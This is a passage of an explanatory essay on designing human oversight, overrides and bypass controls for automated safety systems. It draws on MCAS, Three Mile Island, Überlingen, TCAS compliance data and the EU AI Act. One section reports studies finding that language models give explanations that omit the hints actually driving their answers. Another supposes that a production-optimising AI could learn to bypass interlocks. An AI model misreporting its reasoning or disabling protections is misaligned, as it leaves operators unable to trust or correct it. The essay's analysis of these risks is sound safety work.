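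According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds, even though one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator session.

The safety assessment needed nearly every crew to succeed. Boeing's defenders rightly point out that a procedure for a runaway stabiliser existed and that the earlier Lion Air crew had used its switches successfully, but one crew's success doesn't show that nearly every crew would succeed.

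The second crash shows that an explanation is not always enough, because it has to arrive while the operator can still use it. By March 2019, Boeing and the US regulator had warned airlines about MCAS and told pilots how to disable it. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. After they apparently switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

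The Board recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure could cause when they estimate how pilots will respond. It also recommended that the regulator develop standards for tools that help crews identify the failure behind the alerts. At the chemical plant, the equivalent of the first recommendation would be to simulate the broken thermometer and every alarm it sets off, not only the valve that closes by mistake.

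### Does more automation leave operators worse prepared?

Researchers have tested this question in the laboratory for decades. In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended their 2014 meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" is the degree of automation, which rises as a machine moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The lumberjack effect, named after the way taller trees fall harder, predicts that more automation improves performance while everything works and worsens it when the automation fails.

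The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated Kendall's τ. This number is 1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher rank, −1 if every increase goes with a lower rank, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
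|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and where it is heading. All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, since a lower workload is a benefit.

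The result for breakdowns is the weakest. Only five of the nine experiments found a decline, and the τ of −0.34 measures how consistent the decline was, not how large. An operator who took one second longer to respond would get the same rank as one who caused an explosion at the plant.

The researchers also looked at six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In this group, the average for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90, and they concluded that operators should keep some part in choosing actions if manual takeover is a serious concern. That advice is sensible, but the average comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others didn't measure performance after a breakdown. Most of the experiments in the full analysis also used students as participants.

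Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure-relief equipment using a computerised procedure system with either no automation or one of three degrees of it. The researchers found that automation had no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with a failure, and that situation awareness rose with automation instead of falling.

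Their slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe two more studies with similar results. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on failures, awareness or workload. The participants worked alone. One slide says they were mostly engineers, but another lists them as licensed operators. In an exploratory study from 2009, the automation took a plant from cold start to half power. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when crews had lost track of events, found 17 probable cases, and concluded that the decline they had expected with so much automation had not occurred.

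Wickens and his colleagues replied that the 2020 study had not tested their claim, mainly because the simulated failure was a plant valve that did not close, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. An aid that still works might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

The measure of awareness is also questionable. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, not whether they knew what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate decline. It also didn't measure routine performance.

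The operators' own ratings did support the trade-off, more strongly than the awareness result contradicted it. The test statistic was 5.12 for their reports of being out of the loop and 2.68 for awareness, which only just reached the usual threshold for significance. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because the performance data didn't match them. That is defensible, since people often misjudge their own performance, but their account doesn't explain the ratings.

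In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more broadly that simple and complex work differ in kind, so results from simple tasks can't predict how a control room crew will behave. Licensed crews do have procedures, years of training and colleagues who check their work, any of which might offset the effects researchers see in students working alone.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) continues Jamieson and Skraaning's side of the argument and uses three aviation incidents to challenge definitions that are too narrow. Automation can work exactly as designed and still cause harm because another part of the system gives it false data.

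Both accidents fit that description. MCAS and the condenser logic each responded as designed, MCAS to a false angle-of-attack reading and the condenser logic to a loss of current. Neither the breakdowns in the meta-analysis nor the stuck valve in the simulator reproduces this situation, in which the automation works as designed but takes the wrong action, and the operator has to notice.

The chemical plant's managers can run that test themselves by having the automation act on a false reading in their training simulator and timing how long each crew takes to notice a problem and to identify the false reading. The meta-analysis is the best guide available for an AI that goes silent, and it gives some reason to worry about operators who no longer choose any of the actions.

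### Making hidden automation visible

Engineers call automation transparent when operators can directly observe what it is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it is having. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies that tested the idea with licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator.

In two of the studies, the displays showed what automation was doing at the level of individual components, such as an interlock that stops a pump from starting. Crews performed better with these displays. In the third study, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and crews did not perform better with them.

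The difference may come from how much the crews could work out without help. An interlock that holds a valve shut is invisible until somebody tries to open the valve, so showing it gives the crew new information. Licensed operators know their procedures well and may be able to follow an automated one by watching how the plant responds. Separate displays may also have given them one more place to look when they were already busy.

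This is good evidence for showing the reactor's interlocks and trips on the main screen. It is much weaker evidence for a display about an AI that runs several valves at once, since that AI is more like the automated procedures. An operator also cannot predict the AI's next step from a written procedure, so the display would have to show it. The model described earlier, which opened the feed for twenty seconds to cool an overheating reactor, would have looked far less alarming if the screen had shown in advance how long the feed would stay open.

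### Do explanations help people reject a wrong action?

An explanation can make an operator better at telling right actions from wrong ones, or just more likely to agree with the automation. Many experiments measure total performance, which can't distinguish these effects.

Suppose an AI proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are right. An operator who accepts 80% of proposals, whether they are right or wrong, accepts 72 right ones and rejects 2 wrong ones, for 74 good decisions. If an explanation raises acceptance to 95% for both kinds, the operator makes 86 good decisions and appears much improved, but accepts 9.5 wrong actions, up from 8. The explanation has made things worse overall if accepting a wrong action is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

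Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding ship collisions in a simplified simulation. In one experiment, some participants learned from instructions before the task which features of the situation the aid used. These participants followed its advice more often and performed better. The example above would produce the same result, so better performance alone doesn't show that people became better at catching mistakes.

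In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. A low confidence figure may make people reject more bad advice, but it can also make them reject more good advice, and the two effects may cancel out.

Other results are mixed. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that more transparency helped people decide more accurately when to use automation, but that letting them choose how much information they saw had no further benefit. A plant can therefore reasonably set one standard display for everybody, which also gives a relief operator the same screen as the person they replace.

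*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that more transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but it did make people check the automation less. The paper counts this as a benefit because decisions took less time. However, people checked more when the stakes were high, and they were then better at rejecting wrong advice. A display that discourages checking could therefore make operators worse at rejecting wrong advice in high-stakes decisions.

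Experiments outside control rooms have measured separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report more encouraging results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants solved mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made checking the suggestion easier than solving the maze. They made little difference on easy mazes, where checking already took little effort.

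Mazes and exam questions differ greatly from a reactor, but this result still gives designers a goal. An explanation should name evidence that the operator can compare with another instrument. A message such as "Abnormal thermal behaviour" is hard to check. If the message is "Thermometer A reads 181, thermometer B reads 152", the operator can compare the readings in a second or two and easily see that a thermometer may be faulty.

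Adelard warns that operators may have to diagnose an AI's faults as they emerge, to counteract some of the risks of its autonomy. That would be hard for an operator with only ten minutes, and none of these experiments shows that an explanation would make it possible. Until one does, a plant shouldn't lower its estimate of human error on the grounds that its AI provides explanations.

### A record of the trigger or a story about it

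An explanation can be clear and easy to check but still false. A faithful explanation names the causes without which the action would not have happened, while a plausible one only has to fit what the operator already knows.

A conventional trip is easy to explain faithfully. The controller compares the temperature with a limit, and the log records the comparison that triggered the trip, which is the only possible reason for it.

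Engineers can find out which readings mattered to a trained model's decision by running the model again with changed inputs, since nobody can read its reasons from its calculations. Suppose the AI shuts the reactor down when its danger score passes 0.80, and the score reaches 0.93. When engineers rerun the model with only the pressure reading set back to normal, the score drops to 0.41, but it drops only to 0.92 when they reset the temperature reading instead. The display can then report that the pressure reading triggered the shutdown.

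If two readings are each enough to trigger the shutdown, changing only one of them won't prevent it, so the test has to change pairs of readings as well. A model with six inputs needs 21 extra runs, 6 for single changes and 15 for pairs, which a small model could finish in well under a second. The test identifies the readings the operator should check, but not how the model reached its score. It can mislead if it uses a combination of values that could never occur in the plant, because the model's output for an impossible input may mean very little.

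A language model could produce a much more readable explanation. Given the plant's readings, it might write that cooling flow had fallen, the temperature had begun to rise, and the system had closed the feed as a precaution. Every fact could be true even if a loose wire on the pressure gauge had triggered the closure, and the operator would then check the cooling pump instead of the gauge.

Asking a model to explain its decision doesn't solve this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave language models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons instead.

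In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They put hints in the questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better, but a plant would need evidence about the model it uses.

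One way to test an AI's account of a shutdown is to simulate 200 shutdowns with known triggers, including broken sensors, and count how often the account names the right trigger. The broken sensors are essential because in those cases the true cause differs from the likely one. Until an AI passes such a test, any text it writes should stay off the alarm screen. The AI could still help draft the incident report, with the recorded values beside its text.

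### A message for the reactor's shutdown

Suppose the reactor's trip acts at 180 degrees, and the system injects the reaction-stopping chemical at 190. The cooling water fails and the trip closes the feed. A useless message would be:

> Safety event detected. AI protection has identified abnormal reactor conditions with 97% confidence and is taking appropriate action. No operator response is required.

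The operator learns little more than that something happened. The system could display the same words whether a feed valve had jammed open or a thermometer had broken. The confidence figure looks precise but gives the operator nothing to check, and the last sentence discourages them from looking further.

A useful message would be:

> REACTOR 4: FEED SHUT OFF AUTOMATICALLY, 14:02:07. ONE VALVE NOT CONFIRMED CLOSED.
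>
> Why: Thermometer A 181°C, limit 180. Thermometer B 179°C. Cooling water at 35% of normal flow.
>
> Result: Feed flow zero. Valve 1 closed. Valve 2 position unknown.
>
> Next: Full cooling continues. Chemical injection at 190°C, expected in about 4 minutes at the present rate.
>
> Not measured: Temperature at far end of vessel. Amount of unreacted feed.

The operator can read the top line in two or three seconds and the rest in perhaps fifteen. The two thermometers nearly agree and the cooling water is low, so the shutdown is probably genuine. A separate meter measures the feed flow, so the operator knows that the feed has stopped even though one valve hasn't reported its position. The operator has four minutes to restore the cooling water before the batch is lost.

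If later readings look wrong, for example if pressure keeps rising while both thermometers fall, the last line shows the operator where an undetected hot spot could be.

The display must keep updating its values and show the time of the latest reading beside them. If readings stop arriving, it should replace each number with "unknown". The display also needs its own battery, and the vessel needs a gauge that works without electricity.

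If the AI had triggered the shutdown, the "why" line would have to make that clear:

> The AI detector acted because pressure rose 0.4 bar in 30 seconds. Thermometers A and B are normal at 151°C. The conventional trip has not acted.

This could be a false alarm from a bad pressure gauge or a decomposition that the thermometers register too late. The message leaves both possibilities open, as it should. It directs the operator to check a second pressure gauge, and the feed stays shut in the meantime unless the plant's override rules allow someone to reopen it.

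## Designing the override

An operator who suspects that a faulty pressure gauge has shut down the reactor will want an override to reopen the feed. The override can rescue the plant from an automation error, but it also defeats the protection if the shutdown was correct, and the operator often can't tell whether it was.

### When an override does more harm than good

Suppose an automatic response activates 1,000 times, and 950 of these activations are correct. Operators cancel 10% of the correct activations and 80% of the wrong ones. Their judgement is good, since they are eight times as likely to cancel a wrong activation as a correct one, but they still cancel 95 correct activations and only 40 wrong ones. The override therefore raises the number of activations that go badly from 50 to 105, counting the 95 correct ones cancelled and the 10 wrong ones that still run to the end.

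The override does harm because right actions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. To break even, the operators would have to be 19 times as likely to cancel a wrong action as a right one. Better automation raises that ratio. If 990 actions were right, the same operators would cancel 99 of them to stop 8 wrong ones. They would probably override less often as they came to trust the system, but they would also stop fewer of its mistakes.

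These totals treat the two errors as equally harmful. If M is the loss from cancelling a needed response and W is the loss from letting a wrong one finish, the override in the first example is worth having when

40W > 95M,

which means that a wrong action must do about 2.4 times as much harm as a missing one. The 737 MAX's nose-down commands easily pass this test, because an unneeded one could destroy the aircraft, while pilots could usually lower the nose themselves if a needed one didn't come.

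The reactor is a closer case. The earlier figures give it three real shutdowns and six false ones in thirty years. The same operators would cancel an average of 0.3 real shutdowns and 4.8 false ones. If each cancelled real shutdown leads to an accident costing 1,000 units, the override costs 300 units. It saves 48 units if a false shutdown costs 10, or 480 if it costs 100. The larger saving is optimistic, because a batch that sets solid in the pipes may be lost before anyone can reopen the feed.

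### The cooling that operators turned down

At Three Mile Island, operators overrode a correct automatic response because of a misleading indicator. The relief valve was stuck open, so the reactor was losing water and pressure. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected water at high pressure. Within a few minutes, the operators switched off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

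The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that controls its pressure. The gauge showed the tank filling, and they had learned in training not to let it fill completely, because a full tank can't absorb changes in pressure. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself. A high level in the tank normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water. But the open valve was at the top of the tank, so water and steam were rising into the tank towards the leak while the reactor emptied.

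About half of the core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded in 1979 that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

Within weeks, the US regulator told plants of the same design to keep the injection running until the reactor's water was at least 50°F below its boiling point or another cooling system had taken over. Operators could still reduce the flow, but they first had to check temperature and pressure, which together show whether the water is close to boiling.

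The crew of the Lufthansa A321 over Spain faced the opposite situation. The stall protection was pushing the nose down, and they recovered by switching off the data unit for one of the two frozen sensors, which disabled the protection.

### Paired commands in the air

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control and is the last protection against a mid-air collision. As Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and projects each one forward at its current velocity. If another aircraft is coming too close, TCAS first alerts the pilots. If the danger grows, it issues a command, such as to climb, descend or level off.

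To choose a command, TCAS calculates the separation that a standard climb and a standard descent would each produce, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest command in that direction that still gives enough separation, such as 400 feet.

Two aircraft with TCAS must not both climb or both descend, so the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", which limits the other aircraft to downward commands. Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest that TCAS cuts collision risk about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow their commands.

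A crew that ignores its command loses some of this protection, and one that does the opposite can also make the other crew's correct manoeuvre dangerous. This happened near the German town of Überlingen on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet, both under Zurich's control. The timings come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) and Learmount's coverage of the accident for FlightGlobal.

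About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew disconnected the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend. The Tupolev's crew were already descending and continued to do so. The controller, who couldn't see either command, then repeated his instruction, which may have confirmed their decision.

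The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision. Five seconds later, the Tupolev received a command to increase its climb, but its crew didn't follow that either. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board both. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed beneath it.

The BFU identified the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS command as the immediate causes. It also found that the rules on TCAS were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguity in the international rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret them differently. The Tupolev's crew therefore had no clear rule for choosing between the controller's instruction and the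 TCAS command.

*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) describes two of the investigators' recommendations. Pilots should have to follow a TCAS command unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The second rule matters even when a pilot has a good reason not to follow the command, because the other crew may be relying on that pilot not to do the opposite. International rules now give the command priority over the controller. *Resolution advisories* (2025), guidance from the Swiss regulator BAZL, obliges pilots to act on the command at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control.

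The software version in use in 2002 could reverse a command, but not reliably when two aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height. Version 7.1 detects that the aircraft are still converging and can reverse the commands, so a crew in the Boeing's position might now receive a command to climb.

TCAS's intended successor, ACAS X, chooses commands from a table that engineers compute in advance. The calculation assigns a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing a command. It also treats the pilot's reaction time as uncertain instead of assuming five seconds, which makes some allowance for crews who respond slowly.

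### How often pilots follow the commands

The latest detailed measurements come from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings to examine 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds. It scored each response in two ways. Method A checked whether the aircraft had reached the commanded vertical speed. Method B allowed for the aircraft's initial vertical speed and for how quickly a pilot could change it.

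The overall results appear in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

| Response | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite direction after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

Much of the difference comes from the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed. A pilot who takes the allowed five seconds to react has only three more before the eight-second check. An aircraft that was descending at 1,500 feet per minute when it received a climb command would barely have levelled off by then, even with a perfect response, and one that was descending faster would still be going down. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses for this reason. The 1% figure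 is more believable than the 34%, though they want data from the aircraft's own recorders to settle the question.

The two methods agree more closely on commands to climb or descend. By either method, pilots correctly followed no more than 33% of these commands. Under Method B, about 40% of the pilots responded in the right direction but too weakly, and about 5% went in the opposite direction.

*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) reports an older study of the Boston area, in which pilots fully complied with 13% of commands, partially complied with 64% and manoeuvred the opposite way in 23%. Some of those pilots may have been avoiding the other aircraft by sight. The studies used different criteria, so the figures don't show whether pilots have improved.

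A simple calculation shows how much imperfect compliance could matter. Let c be the chance that a crew follows its command, and suppose that a crew that doesn't follow it acts as if it had no TCAS. When both aircraft are equipped, the fraction of the original risk that remains is

c²/62 + 2c(1 − c)/8 + (1 − c)².

If c is 0.55, about 0.27 of the risk remains, so TCAS cuts the risk less than fourfold. If c is 0.95, it cuts the risk about 35-fold. The calculation treats weak responses as no help, though they usually help a little, and leaves out the extra danger from opposite responses. It also assumes that the two crews decide independently.

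The radar data is also at least six years old. The airline association IATA planned to add indicators based on Method B to its flight-data service in 2025, and these should eventually provide a better measurement.

### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

If pilots must nearly always obey a TCAS command, there is a strong case for letting the autopilot carry it out, because the pilots contribute very little judgement but still add a delay. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as describing TCAS as a "semi-automatic system" in which the only permitted procedure after a command is to follow it. The crew has only seconds, the manoeuvre is brief, and they can return to their previous altitude afterwards. TCAS also has information the pilots lack about which direction the other aircraft has been told to go.

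According to 50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped the A380 and A350 to fly the commands automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would react slowly or incorrectly. To argue for using the function, Airbus cites the EUROCONTROL finding that crews fail to follow commands correctly more than 40% of the time. Airbus sells the function, but the radar data supports its argument.

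Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully with the advisories in 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance, but changing the traffic display had no significant effect. Automating the manoeuvre raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which an aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude.

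Pilots may take over because a command to climb towards another aircraft looks like a mistake. They also have little practice with such commands. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a pilot survey, reports that training covers crossing commands only about 30% of the time. Airlines that automate the manoeuvre should therefore train pilots on the commands that look most wrong. Pilots should still be able to disconnect the autopilot, because TCAS may not detect a failing engine or a false altitude signal.

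### Choosing an override design

The right override depends on how much time the person has and which mistake the designer most needs to prevent.

| Design | Time scale it suits | Error it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override until the action is complete | Seconds to a few minutes | A person cancels a correct action | A harmful wrong action also runs to the end |
| A stronger control input | A few seconds or less | The machine acts on a false alarm while the person is alert | A startled person may press the control by reflex |
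| A deliberate two-step cancel | Minutes | A person cancels by accident or in a hurry | Someone who is sincerely mistaken will complete both steps |
| A delay in which a person may veto | Half a minute to hours | A false alarm triggers an irreversible action | The delay uses up time in a real emergency |
| Limited automatic authority | Any, if a partial action buys time | A wrong action would do serious harm at full strength | A real hazard may need full strength at once |

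**Overrides should be blocked until the action is complete.** The American nuclear standard IEEE 603 requires automatic protective actions to continue to completion once they start. Designers need to define completion carefully. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started as intended, and the harm came from operators reducing their flow too soon. For the chemical reactor, the action should count as complete when the contents are cool, not when the feed closes.

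Drivers have no time for a confirmation screen, so a car's override can require a stronger input instead. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, allows a deliberate action such as pressing the accelerator to the floor to interrupt the braking. This works well if the driver is already steering around the obstacle, but a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake can also interrupt the automatic braking that could have corrected the error.

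If cancelling an automated safety response takes two steps, the second needs to bring in new information, such as a reading from a separate gauge or the opinion of a colleague who hasn't been watching the same screen. An "Are you sure?" prompt would not have helped at Three Mile Island, because the operators were already confident in their decision.

An override can be a delay during which a person can veto the automated action. Some gas fire-suppression systems, for example, sound an alarm before releasing the gas and have an abort switch that a person must hold down to prevent the release. If the person lets go or collapses, the system releases the gas. The action should normally go ahead unless someone vetoes it, because the people who would have to approve it may be the ones in danger.

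Designers can limit the authority of an automated safety response. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, for example, can act only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. Such a limit works even if no one diagnoses the fault in time. It suits responses where too much action is more dangerous than too little.

A stricter alternative is to require a person's approval before any action. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish this from supervisory override, in which the system acts by itself and a person can interrupt it. They recommend full automation for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as preventing cascading electrical failures, and prior approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service. But many safety responses are both urgent and high-consequence. If a reactor overheats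 in two minutes, the system has to act without approval, and a person can only approve later steps such as restarting.

The reactor could use several designs in one sequence. After the conventional trip closes the feed, nobody can reopen it until temperature and pressure have stayed normal on separate gauges for ten minutes. The operator then needs a colleague to confirm the restart. The system starts the irreversible chemical injection at 190 degrees unless the operator holds down a switch to delay it, and at 195 degrees it injects regardless. This assumes that the chemical still works when injected at 195 degrees, which the engineers would have to test.

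If only the AI has triggered a shutdown, the plant can allow an earlier restart once a second pressure gauge reads normal. If the operator is wrong to restart, the conventional trip will still protect the reactor against most overheatings. It won't protect against a decomposition that the thermometers register too late, so the second gauge must be able to detect one.

### Controlling bypasses

An override cancels a safety response that has already started, while a bypass disables the response beforehand. If a hazard occurs during a bypass, there is no response for anyone to judge. Plants can't avoid bypasses altogether, because technicians need to calibrate sensors without shutting the process down.

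Even a short bypass can cancel much of the benefit of redundancy. The reactor's two-channel response fails on 9.6×10⁻⁴ of demands. Bypassing both channels together for eight hours a year adds 8/8,760, or 9.1×10⁻⁴, which nearly doubles that figure. Bypassing one channel at a time, for eight hours each, raises it by less than 2%. These figures hold if an overheating is equally likely at any hour, but plants often bypass protection during startup, when conditions are least stable.

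This contributed to an explosion at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008. The plant used a heated vessel to break down waste containing methomyl, a pesticide. Interlocks were meant to keep the waste out until the vessel held hot solvent, so that the methomyl would decompose gradually as it entered.

According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2011 report, the vessel's heater was too weak for the job, and operators had long worked around this by bypassing the interlocks and feeding waste in early. During a startup that August, methomyl built up in the vessel and then decomposed in a runaway reaction. The vessel exploded and killed two workers. No AI was involved, but an AI that optimises production could learn the same workaround if it had access to the bypass.

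The operators' workaround solved a real problem, so more discipline alone might not have stopped it. The plant also needed a better heater. Managers should treat a frequent bypass as evidence of a design fault.

Good bypass management has four parts. Someone who isn't responsible for production approves the bypass after reading why it is necessary. The approval expires after a fixed time, and extending it requires a new decision. The operator's main screen shows the bypass continuously, including after a change of shift. The plant puts substitute protection in place before the bypass begins. For the reactor, this could be a person whose only job is to watch a separate thermometer and close a hand valve. If that person would miss one overheating in ten, the eight-hour bypass of both channels adds 9.1×10⁻⁵ instead of 9.1×10⁻⁴.

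TCAS shows how these controls can fail in ordinary use. Pilots can select a mode that gives traffic alerts but no commands, which is legitimate after certain failures. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 airline flights in a 14-day period, or 0.6%, spent at least five minutes in this mode at higher altitudes. They believe most of the crews selected it by mistake. The screen still shows nearby traffic in this mode, so crews may not notice that they have lost part of their protection.

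Time limits fail too. Most European rules let an aircraft fly with TCAS out of service for up to 10 days, and the limit in German airspace is 3. Fourteen aircraft reported TCAS out of service on all 14 days of radar data. The data can't show whether those reports were accurate, but an aviation authority could use it to find such aircraft and check.

False alarms make bypasses more likely. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* describes a simulator study in which pilots faced attacks that disrupted TCAS. Crews who thought the system was malfunctioning were likely to switch it to alerts only, or to standby. Letting people reject a single bad action may therefore keep them from disabling the useful ones as well.

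### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
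- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical reactors aren't on that list, though their equipment may fall under the Act through product-safety law. Cars and aircraft mostly come under their own legislation.

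Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A stop button is no safeguard if stopping is dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight or a robotaxi on a railway crossing. The phrase "in a safe state" partly addresses this problem, since a button that merely cuts the power would not be enough. But a provider can comply only if such a state exists and the system can still reach it after someone presses the button. A robotaxi has to drive to a safe place before it stops, so the part that does this must keep working when the rest of the system has failed.

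The button also doesn't help an operator who can't judge when to press it. Adelard warns that as an AI's autonomy increases, operators find it harder to detect and control its failures, and that a wrong but highly plausible output may show no visible symptoms. When a system makes decisions in real time, human oversight may amount to reviewing logs afterwards. An operator can have the training, authority and controls that the Act requires and still make the wrong choice, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

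The article mentions the danger of trusting a machine too much but not the danger of overriding one that is right. In the example of 1,000 activations, adding an override would more than double the bad outcomes. The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow restrictions on such an override. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and that its oversight measures can include built-in limits that the AI cannot override. A conventional trip around an AI controller is one such limit.

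The best way to meet the requirement is usually a button that stops the AI but leaves the protection running. The conventional trip then stays on, whether the AI runs the reactor or is an extra trigger. The same separation would make the proposed emergency shut-offs for AI models less dangerous. If the AI is the only detector, pressing the button leaves a person to watch for the hazard. The plant should therefore stop the process first, unless that person has the instruments and time to do the job.

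## Testing, updating and watching the system in service

A stop button that leaves the conventional trip running protects the reactor only if the trip still works. Technicians check this with scheduled *proof tests*, in which they simulate a demand and see whether the channel responds.

### What a proof test finds and what it can break

A test covers only the parts it exercises. Technicians often feed the transmitter an artificial signal equivalent to 180 degrees. If the valve closes, the transmitter, controller and valve work, but the thermometer could still be faulty. Heating the thermometer in an oven tests it too, but doesn't reveal residue around its pocket in the vessel. To avoid stopping production, some plants move the valve only a tenth of the way. This shows that it hasn't seized, but not that it can shut off the flow.

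A real shutdown exercises the whole response under real conditions, so engineers should study the log of every shutdown as if it were a test. They need to check each channel separately, because one working channel can hide the failure of another.

More testing isn't always better. If technicians bypass a single channel for τ hours during each test while the reactor keeps running, its average probability of failure on demand is about

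λT/2 + τ/T,

which is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). With the earlier failure rate and an eight-hour bypass, the best interval is about four months, which gives 5.7×10⁻³. Yearly testing gives 9.7×10⁻³. Monthly testing gives 1.2×10⁻², because the channel spends so much time out of service.

Technicians can also introduce faults into a channel while working on it. At Three Mile Island, a closed valve on each of two lines kept emergency water from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident. Technicians had tested that system two days earlier and may have forgotten to reopen the valves, although President Carter's commission could not establish this. One lapse seems to have disabled both lines, though the delay probably made little difference to the outcome.

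Testing every channel on the same day with the same crew makes this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose a technician has a 1 in 500 chance of leaving the first channel miscalibrated or switched off, and repeats the mistake on the second channel half the time. About one annual test in 1,000 would disable both channels until the next test. That adds 0.001 to the pair's failure probability and roughly doubles it, though the beta factor may already include some of these mistakes. If different crews test the channels six months apart with different reference instruments, and their mistakes are independent, the added risk falls to about 1 in 250,000.

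### How a trained model goes out of date

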